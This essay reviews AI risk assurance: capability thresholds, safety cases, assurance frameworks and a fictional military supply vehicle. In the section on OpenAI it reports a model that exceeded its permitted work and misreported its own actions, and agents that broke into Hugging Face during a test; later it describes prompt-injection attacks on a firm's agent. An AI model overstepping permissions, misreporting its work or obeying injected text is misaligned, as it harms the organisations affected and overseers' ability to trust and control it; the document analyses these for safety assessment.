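California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability. It is easier to prove that a company broke a promise to keep its jailbreak rate below 1% than a promise to have "appropriate" safeguards, so the law may encourage vague wording unless regulators also demand detail.

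### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to release it in October. The model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two tests, which covered whether it stayed within the work it had permission to do and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

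These were alignment tests, which measure what a model tends to do, whereas the Critical threshold for hacking concerns what a model can do. The two are most worrying together, because a model that exceeds its permissions but can't break into anything is mostly a nuisance. GPT-6.1 Astra came from a line of models that could break into systems.

Here a test result led directly to a decision, without anyone having to predict a particular accident. But knowing that a model is worse than its predecessor isn't enough to estimate its risk. Suppose the old model exceeded its permissions in one task in 20,000 and the new one in one in 10,000. Over ten million tasks, the new model would cause 1,000 incidents instead of 500. The harm from the extra 500 would depend on which systems the model could access and how quickly the monitoring stopped it. OpenAI could reasonably withhold the model without knowing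 this, but it would need to know much more to justify releasing a model that had failed.

Even if a developer cancels a model's release, using the model inside the company still carries risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know much less about how they make decisions about internal use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment test that can block a model from internal use, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also lists alignment tests and close monitoring under internal deployment.

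On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed an earlier check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that standard "aspirational".

### Anthropic acts on a forecast

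Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

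OpenAI's August warning about Astra concerned an existing model, and more testing settled the question within a month. Developers can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The argument for acting before it exists is that its safeguards may take longer to build than the model takes to train. Campos and colleagues recommend forecasting for this reason, along with testing the model during training to check the forecast.

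A forecast is harder for outsiders to verify than a test score, and a company with a deadline could produce an optimistic one. Anthropic's wording limits that problem because either a forecast or an observed speed-up is enough to bring the stricter rules into force. A forecast can therefore trigger the rules early, but an optimistic one can't stop them from applying once the company has observed the speed-up.

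### Safety for what?

A more basic objection is that capability thresholds are not safety thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from safety engineering but dropped the requirements that come with them. They are mainly concerned about armed forces that adopt general-purpose models based on the companies' tests.

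Traditionally, a safety case covers a specific application in a defined environment. The acceptable level of risk is set first, and the evidence then has to show that the system meets it. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. A capability threshold doesn't specify an application, environment or acceptable rate of harm, so it can't be used to show that a system meets a defence standard such as MIL-STD-882E.

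Suppose an army uses a general-purpose model to turn radio messages into a list of enemy positions. The developer reports that the model is below every threshold for hacking and biological weapons. The main hazard in this use is that the model will miscopy one digit of a map reference and place the enemy in a village. The developer's tests did not measure how often the model makes that kind of error.

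Khlaaf and Myers West contrast the companies' vague targets with safety integrity levels, which engineers use to specify how reliably a protective function must work. At the lowest level, the function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, it may fail no more than 0.01% of those times. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which would put its refusals at the lowest level. The comparison is rather unfair, because the testers chose prompts meant to defeat the model and refusal is only one of several protections. But an engineer would have had to state the required level before the test.

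A general-purpose model has no single context of use. When OpenAI decides whether to release a model, it can't assess the hazards in every army, hospital and bank that might use it. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same difficulty in risk management, which usually starts by defining a system's intended use and boundaries. Other companies adapt frontier models and build them into products that the developer may never see. Some dangers also arise before a model has any customers. A thief could steal the model during training, or the model could break into another company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's agents did to the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. A developer needs some rule for these cases, and a test of what the model can do is a sensible place to start.

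This reply justifies developers' use of capability thresholds, but it doesn't help the army with its map references. The army knows its own context and can count the wrong digits itself, so it must do its own safety assessment whatever the developer's tests found.

Developers could also supply more context than they usually do. Meta's framework describes an attack on a fully updated corporate network with strong protections, and the risk models that Campos and colleagues propose would specify an attacker, a target and an amount of damage. No single scenario covers everything a model might do, but each gives developers a specific situation in which to interpret a test score. Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss many of the capabilities that companies test for as speculative. That criticism is no longer convincing for hacking, now that Astra has found and exploited unknown flaws in hardened software.

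Their objection about who sets the limits is harder to answer. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should only estimate the risk, and society decides how much of it to accept. Even if general-purpose models have no single context, that doesn't explain why their developers should decide how much danger the public accepts. Campos and colleagues, who support capability thresholds, agree that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving its model but argues that a private company should not have made that decision.

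## Does the separation help, and how can the two results be joined?

Separating measurement from decisions about risk prevents some mistakes but can leave gaps between the teams that do the work. Kapusta and colleagues propose closing those gaps with a single structured argument that draws on both kinds of work.

### A passing average with a failed part

If an assessor averages all the results, good scores on minor matters can outweigh a bad score on a dangerous one. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, propose a scoring framework and try it on a fictional firm introducing a custom agent and Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The firm tests for leaks of sensitive data and for abuse of the agent, mainly through prompt injection, in which someone writes text that tricks the agent into ignoring its instructions.

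| Risk | Weight | Score | Score needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | 60% | 85% | 80% | Pass |
| Prompt injection and abuse | 40% | 77% | 80% | Fail |
| Overall | | 81.8% | 80% | "Green with Exceptions" |

Automated attacks on the agent succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but the firm's board still gets a green result. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that averages can hide failures. In their framework, the failed risk creates an exception record and triggers compulsory repairs, so an attentive board would know about it. But if data protection scored 100% and the agent's other controls stayed the same, the total would still reach 80% even with 84% of the attacks succeeding.

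MIL-STD-882E avoids the problem with averages by rating each hazard individually, so excellent data protection could never lower the risk rating of a collision. A combined assessment could also avoid it by failing the whole system if any one risk exceeded its limit. The problem is therefore a good reason to set a separate limit for each risk, but not necessarily to have separate teams.

### Separate teams and one accountable person

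People tend to look for evidence that they are right, which is the better reason for separate teams. In *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias*, 42 graduate students designed significantly more tests to confirm that software met its specification than to show that it didn't. For *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*, Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm surveyed 60 software practitioners. Of these, 87% considered bias a concern in testing and 70% thought it affected their own work. They also asked 12 people to work out the hidden rule behind a dice game, and found that working together often led to groupthink.

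A safety engineer who hasn't attended the detector team's meetings may therefore be more likely to ask about smoke. But neither study compared separate teams with combined ones, so this is only a plausible inference.

Separation also makes it clearer that a person has to accept the risk. An official who has signed for the risk can be held responsible for a farmer's death in a way that a test score can't. But several separate approvals can blur responsibility, as when a British project has its ethical approval but is still waiting for its safety case. The army could avoid this by having one official see all the results before signing, while the teams still work independently.

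### The robot that passes two reviews

The main objection to separation is that specialists in different disciplines can all miss the same hazard. For example, the safety board for the robot described by Kapusta and colleagues checked its mechanical parts but not the effect of doctored images. Penetration testers, who try to break into computer systems, could miss the same danger if they looked only for familiar software weaknesses. The robot would then pass both reviews, even though a specially printed patch or false sensor data could make it move dangerously.

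The two groups also describe danger differently. Security specialists write about threats and exploits, and safety engineers write about hazards and mishaps. Lawyers and ethicists may write about compliance or bias without using either set of terms. A safety engineer could read a security report and not recognise that one of its findings could be used to injure somebody.

A defender of separation could fairly reply that the safety board simply did its job badly. The military standard tells analysts to consider software and the operating environment, so the patch belonged in the hazard log as a cause of dangerous movement. But the board can only list causes it knows about, and the people who know about printed patches work in another office. A practical solution would be for the safety engineers to give the security team a list of dangerous movements and ask how an attacker could cause each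 one.

### Harms that neither team looks for

Harms to rights can be missed in a different way. The supply vehicle films farmers all day. This doesn't affect the detector's miss rate or injure anyone, so it could be missing from both the test report and the hazard log. Kapusta and colleagues point out that much of the literature on risk isn't designed for harms that are not directly physical. Under their broader definition, the filming would count as a harm.

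After adding the filming to the hazard log, the analyst still has to rate it. Its probability is easy to rate because the filming is certain to happen, but the military standard defines severity by injuries, environmental damage and financial loss. The army would have to write its own scale for harm to privacy, or assess that harm separately, as UK defence does with ethical risk.

Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, try to cover both safety and fundamental rights in one assurance process for the EU AI Act. They use the operational design domain throughout and turn some of the remaining risks into restrictions on use. Such restrictions would suit the supply vehicle, because the army could bar it from recording near houses. But they treat seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including safety and privacy,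 as equally important. That wouldn't help an official who had to choose between keeping the footage for accident investigators and deleting it to protect farmers' privacy.

### The same test three times

Separate reviews can also duplicate work. Kapusta and colleagues describe developers who must rerun tests or write several slightly different reports to satisfy parallel offices.

This can waste evidence as well as time. If three offices each run 200 trials of the supply vehicle's detector and each sees four misses, each can report only that the true miss rate is probably between 0.6% and 5%. Together they have 12 misses in 600 trials, which narrows the range to about 1% to 3.5%. They can combine the results only if they tested the same version of the detector in comparable conditions.

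Some repetition is worthwhile, because a second team that collects its own images may discover that the first team's were too easy. The offices could therefore share their raw results but interpret them separately.

### One claim for the whole system

Kapusta and colleagues want a programme to build its whole assessment around the single claim that the system, used within its limits, will do its job and will not create unacceptable risks at any point in its life. A supply vehicle that stopped at every bush would fail the first part, and one that delivered on time but often hit people would fail the second. Because both parts must be true, a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other.

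The work has three phases. In the first, developers describe the system, the people it affects, its AI components and its foreseeable misuse. They divide the main claim into smaller ones, decide what evidence each needs, and agree on how reviewers will examine the case. They also plan how to keep the case up to date once the system is in use.

In the second phase, the team runs tests and analyses, fixes the problems it finds and checks that the fixes work. It adds the results to the assurance case as it goes. Early tests may be exploratory, and later ones should resemble real operations. The phase ends only when the relevant stakeholders have reviewed and accepted the case for the main claim.

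The third phase lasts as long as the system is in service. Staff monitor performance and conditions, collect complaints and incident reports, and control changes such as retraining. They reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when they identify an unanticipated risk. If the system leaves its defined scope or its risks become unacceptable, it is no longer assured.

The framework is meant to reuse existing work. Specialists keep their own methods, and a hazard analysis, a security report and a legal review can all become evidence in the same case. For the robot, a claim that nobody can make it move dangerously by manipulating its sensors would have no supporting evidence. A reviewer could see that gap, but only if somebody had thought to write the claim.

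Kapusta and colleagues leave others to set the acceptable level of risk, choose the assessment methods and decide who should do what. Developers have some influence over how strictly they are examined, because they set the criteria stakeholders use to express their confidence. A programme would therefore still need something like the military standard's rules on who accepts each level of risk. Kapusta and colleagues also describe the steps only at a high level, and acknowledge that practical use will require more detail.

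### An assurance case for the supply vehicle

Here is a short case for the fictional vehicle. Its main claim is that on the fenced track, in daylight and below 15 km/h, the vehicle will keep the camp supplied without unacceptable risk for as long as the army uses it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence or reasoning | Metric or hazard argument? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The vehicle delivers what the camp needs | The share of trial deliveries that arrive on time | Metric |
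| 2. The detector finds people on this track | The 2% miss rate with its interval, and separate results for children and for people who are crouching or carrying straw | Metric |
| 3. The army knows the main ways the vehicle could hurt someone | Hazard analysis, accident records, and conversations with drivers and farmers | Hazard argument |
| 4. If the detector misses someone, the vehicle still stops | The backup brake's failure rate, and reasons to believe that nothing disables both systems | Both |
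| 5. An attacker can't easily make the vehicle hit someone | Trials with printed patterns and radio jamming, chosen from the hazards under claim 3 | Both |
| 6. The footage doesn't expose farmers to unacceptable harm | Limits on who can watch it and how long the army keeps it, checked against access records | Both |
| 7. The remaining risk is acceptable | The estimate of 0.0008 expected deaths, its uncertainty, and a named official's decision | Both, plus a decision |
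| 8. The other claims stay true | Counts of people on the track, checks on visibility, and new tests after every update | Metrics, with limits that trigger a review |

Claim 3 needs a hazard argument because no score for the detector would reveal that the load can slide off on a slope. Once an analyst has thought of that hazard, engineers can measure how hard the vehicle can brake before the straps fail.

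Smoke doesn't change the detector's clear-weather score, but it defeats claim 4 because it can disable both the detector and the backup brake. Claim 7 then fails because it relies on a risk estimate that is now too low. The main claim depends on all eight supporting claims, so it fails too. If the army instead averaged the eight claims with equal weight, the vehicle would score 75%.

An engineer would call the smoke a defeater, a reason to doubt a claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous assurance cases, calls for teams to search for defeaters systematically and record how they resolved each one. The army could resolve this one by making the vehicle stop in low visibility and testing that it does. *Assurance 2.0* also describes a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false. Someone assigned to argue that the vehicle was dangerous would probably think of smoke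 quite early.

Some assumptions in a case can be false and still useful. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) calls these "felicitous falsehoods" and recommends checking whether each is "true enough". The assumption that every unbraked encounter kills somebody is false, but it makes the estimate more cautious. Assuming that the detector and brake fail independently makes the vehicle look safer than it is, because their failures are not independent in smoke.

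Small doubts about separate claims also add up. If reviewers were 95% sure of each of the eight claims, and their doubts were independent, they should be only about 66% sure that all eight were true. The claims here overlap, so that figure is rough, but the overall case can still be weak even if each claim is nearly convincing.

Claim 8 is there because the evidence will go out of date. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) contrasts traditional cases, which engineers write during design and don't expect to update often, with dynamic ones that use safety indicators from operations. For the supply vehicle, the number of people on the track would be a good indicator, because a gap in the fence could let more people onto the track and raise the risk without changing the detector's score.

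### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases help. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little serious research into whether the effort spent on them would do more good elsewhere. The main study they identified relied on earlier literature and interviews, and they describe reports of successful large projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". All three work at the University of York, where researchers helped to develop the modern safety case, so they had no obvious reason to play down the evidence.

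They also explain why good evidence is scarce. Serious accidents are rare, few safety cases are public, and a company is unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers can compare results. They suggest comparing three approaches to aircraft software: an explicit safety case, a detailed hazard log and the usual certification documents. Researchers would assess how well engineers understood the hazards, then count software-related safety events over five years. A clearer argument might plausibly help little with a conventional wheel brake but reduce incidents with an autonomous taxiing system. If so, the supply vehicle might benefit too, because it is also an unfamiliar system.

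Practitioners tend to view assurance cases positively. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, found that practitioners considered the cases useful across disciplines, but had trouble with weak tools, poor integration with other work and a shortage of experienced staff. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners, 11 of whom had built cases that combined safety, security and other qualities. Combining these qualities in one case is therefore feasible, but the people who write the cases are not the best judges of whether the cases prevent accidents.

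MITRE (2025), Kapusta's employer, ranks a reasoned assurance case above accumulated test evidence, and both above a bare assertion. This order makes sense for how well each supports a claim, since a good case includes the test evidence and explains why it is relevant. The ranking doesn't show that organisations with assurance cases have fewer accidents.

A safety case can make things worse. A British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, and the official inquiry cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the inquiry found that safety cases had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety. One accident doesn't show how often this happens.

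Several weaknesses could produce a case like that. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that teams sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), reviewers who have to hunt for the argument and evidence may end up checking the presentation instead. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that cases written as paperwork become "shelf-ware". It recommends looking for ways in which the system is unsafe, and argues that better practice doesn't require new notations or tools.

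### Confirmation bias

An engineer who sets out to argue that a vehicle is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. The software company BlackBerry QNX cites some evidence that Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing these arguments, encourages the bias because the analyst starts out trying to show that the system is safe.

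In a 2014 mailing-list post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin disputes that safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. The experiment with 42 students somewhat supports this view, because people showed the same bias when they were only designing tests. An army that abandoned assurance cases and relied on test reports would still have the problem, and it might be harder to see, because a test report need not explain why anyone chose those tests.

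Defeaters are the most direct remedy available, and Diemert and colleagues found that some practitioners use them against bias. But they are far from routine. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports a search of two decades of publications that frequently turned up partial assurance cases with no mention of defeaters. A team could also list a few easy defeaters and dismiss them all, so someone outside the team should be able to add more.

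### Evidence from AI

Assurance cases for AI are newer, and there is even less evidence about them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes their adoption for general-purpose AI as limited and their suitability as contested, although several leading developers refer to them in their safety frameworks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates for turning ethical and safety concerns into explicit claims with a baseline for comparison. Templates could help the army remember to consider the filming of farmers, but they could also make it easier to fill in a case without thinking.

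The most direct evidence of an effect on decisions comes from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. The paper adds explicit checks of understanding to an assurance case and reports that this changed the decision, the system and the safety justification. When the method's developers struggled to understand one part of the problem well enough, they could sometimes resolve this by changing another part. Similarly, an army that couldn't work out how the supply vehicle behaves in smoke could approve it only for clear days. The developers were reporting on their own method and had no comparison group, so the paper shows that an assurance case can change a decision, but not that the new decision was better.

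### Thirteen frameworks and a fourteenth

Lupo and colleagues also compared thirteen existing frameworks for auditing or assuring trustworthy AI, which they selected from about 19,000 publications. They scored each from 0 to 5 in three areas. Governance covers claims, risks and limits, operations covers how a system produces evidence, and audit covers how assessors turn that evidence into a conclusion. Level 1 means static documents and level 4 means that the framework is ready for continuous, automated assurance. These are some of the results:

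| Framework | Governance | Operations | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ALTAI, the EU expert group's self-assessment list | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CapAI, a procedure for checking conformity with the EU AI Act | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| SMACTR, a five-stage audit process | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hybrid-DLT, which keeps audit logs on a blockchain | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| TAIP, the proposal by Lupo and colleagues | 4 | 4 | 4 |

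None of the thirteen frameworks scored above 3 for governance or above 2 for audit. A framework got credit only for what it supplied, such as a template or a data format, and not for telling organisations to produce one. NIST scored zero for audit because its framework has no defined method for reaching an audit conclusion. The comparison didn't measure harm, so it can't show whether organisations that follow NIST's advice have more accidents. It also left out established safety standards such as MIL-STD-882E and ISO 14971.

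Lupo and colleagues designed the scale, defined level 4 around the kind of system they were proposing, and then scored their own proposal, which was the only one to reach level 4 in all three areas. They acknowledge that this could bias the result, and point to their strict scoring rules as a safeguard. Strict rules can limit generous marking, but they can't correct for criteria that favour one framework. The results also contain small inconsistencies. For example, they class SMACTR as process-heavy in the text but group it with mainly principles-based frameworks in the results table. Independent assessors should repeat the scoring before anyone uses it to choose a framework.

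Hybrid-DLT's scores are useful even without the ranking. It scored 4 for collecting evidence but 0 for governance, because it has no limits for judging that evidence. With a similar system, the army could record every time the supply vehicle passed close to a farmer and still have no rule for when to stop using the vehicle.

The scale's scoring rules also prevent a framework's strength in one area from compensating for weakness in another. TAIP's own weighted average allows this, which is how the fictional firm got a green result for an agent that had failed its prompt-injection test.
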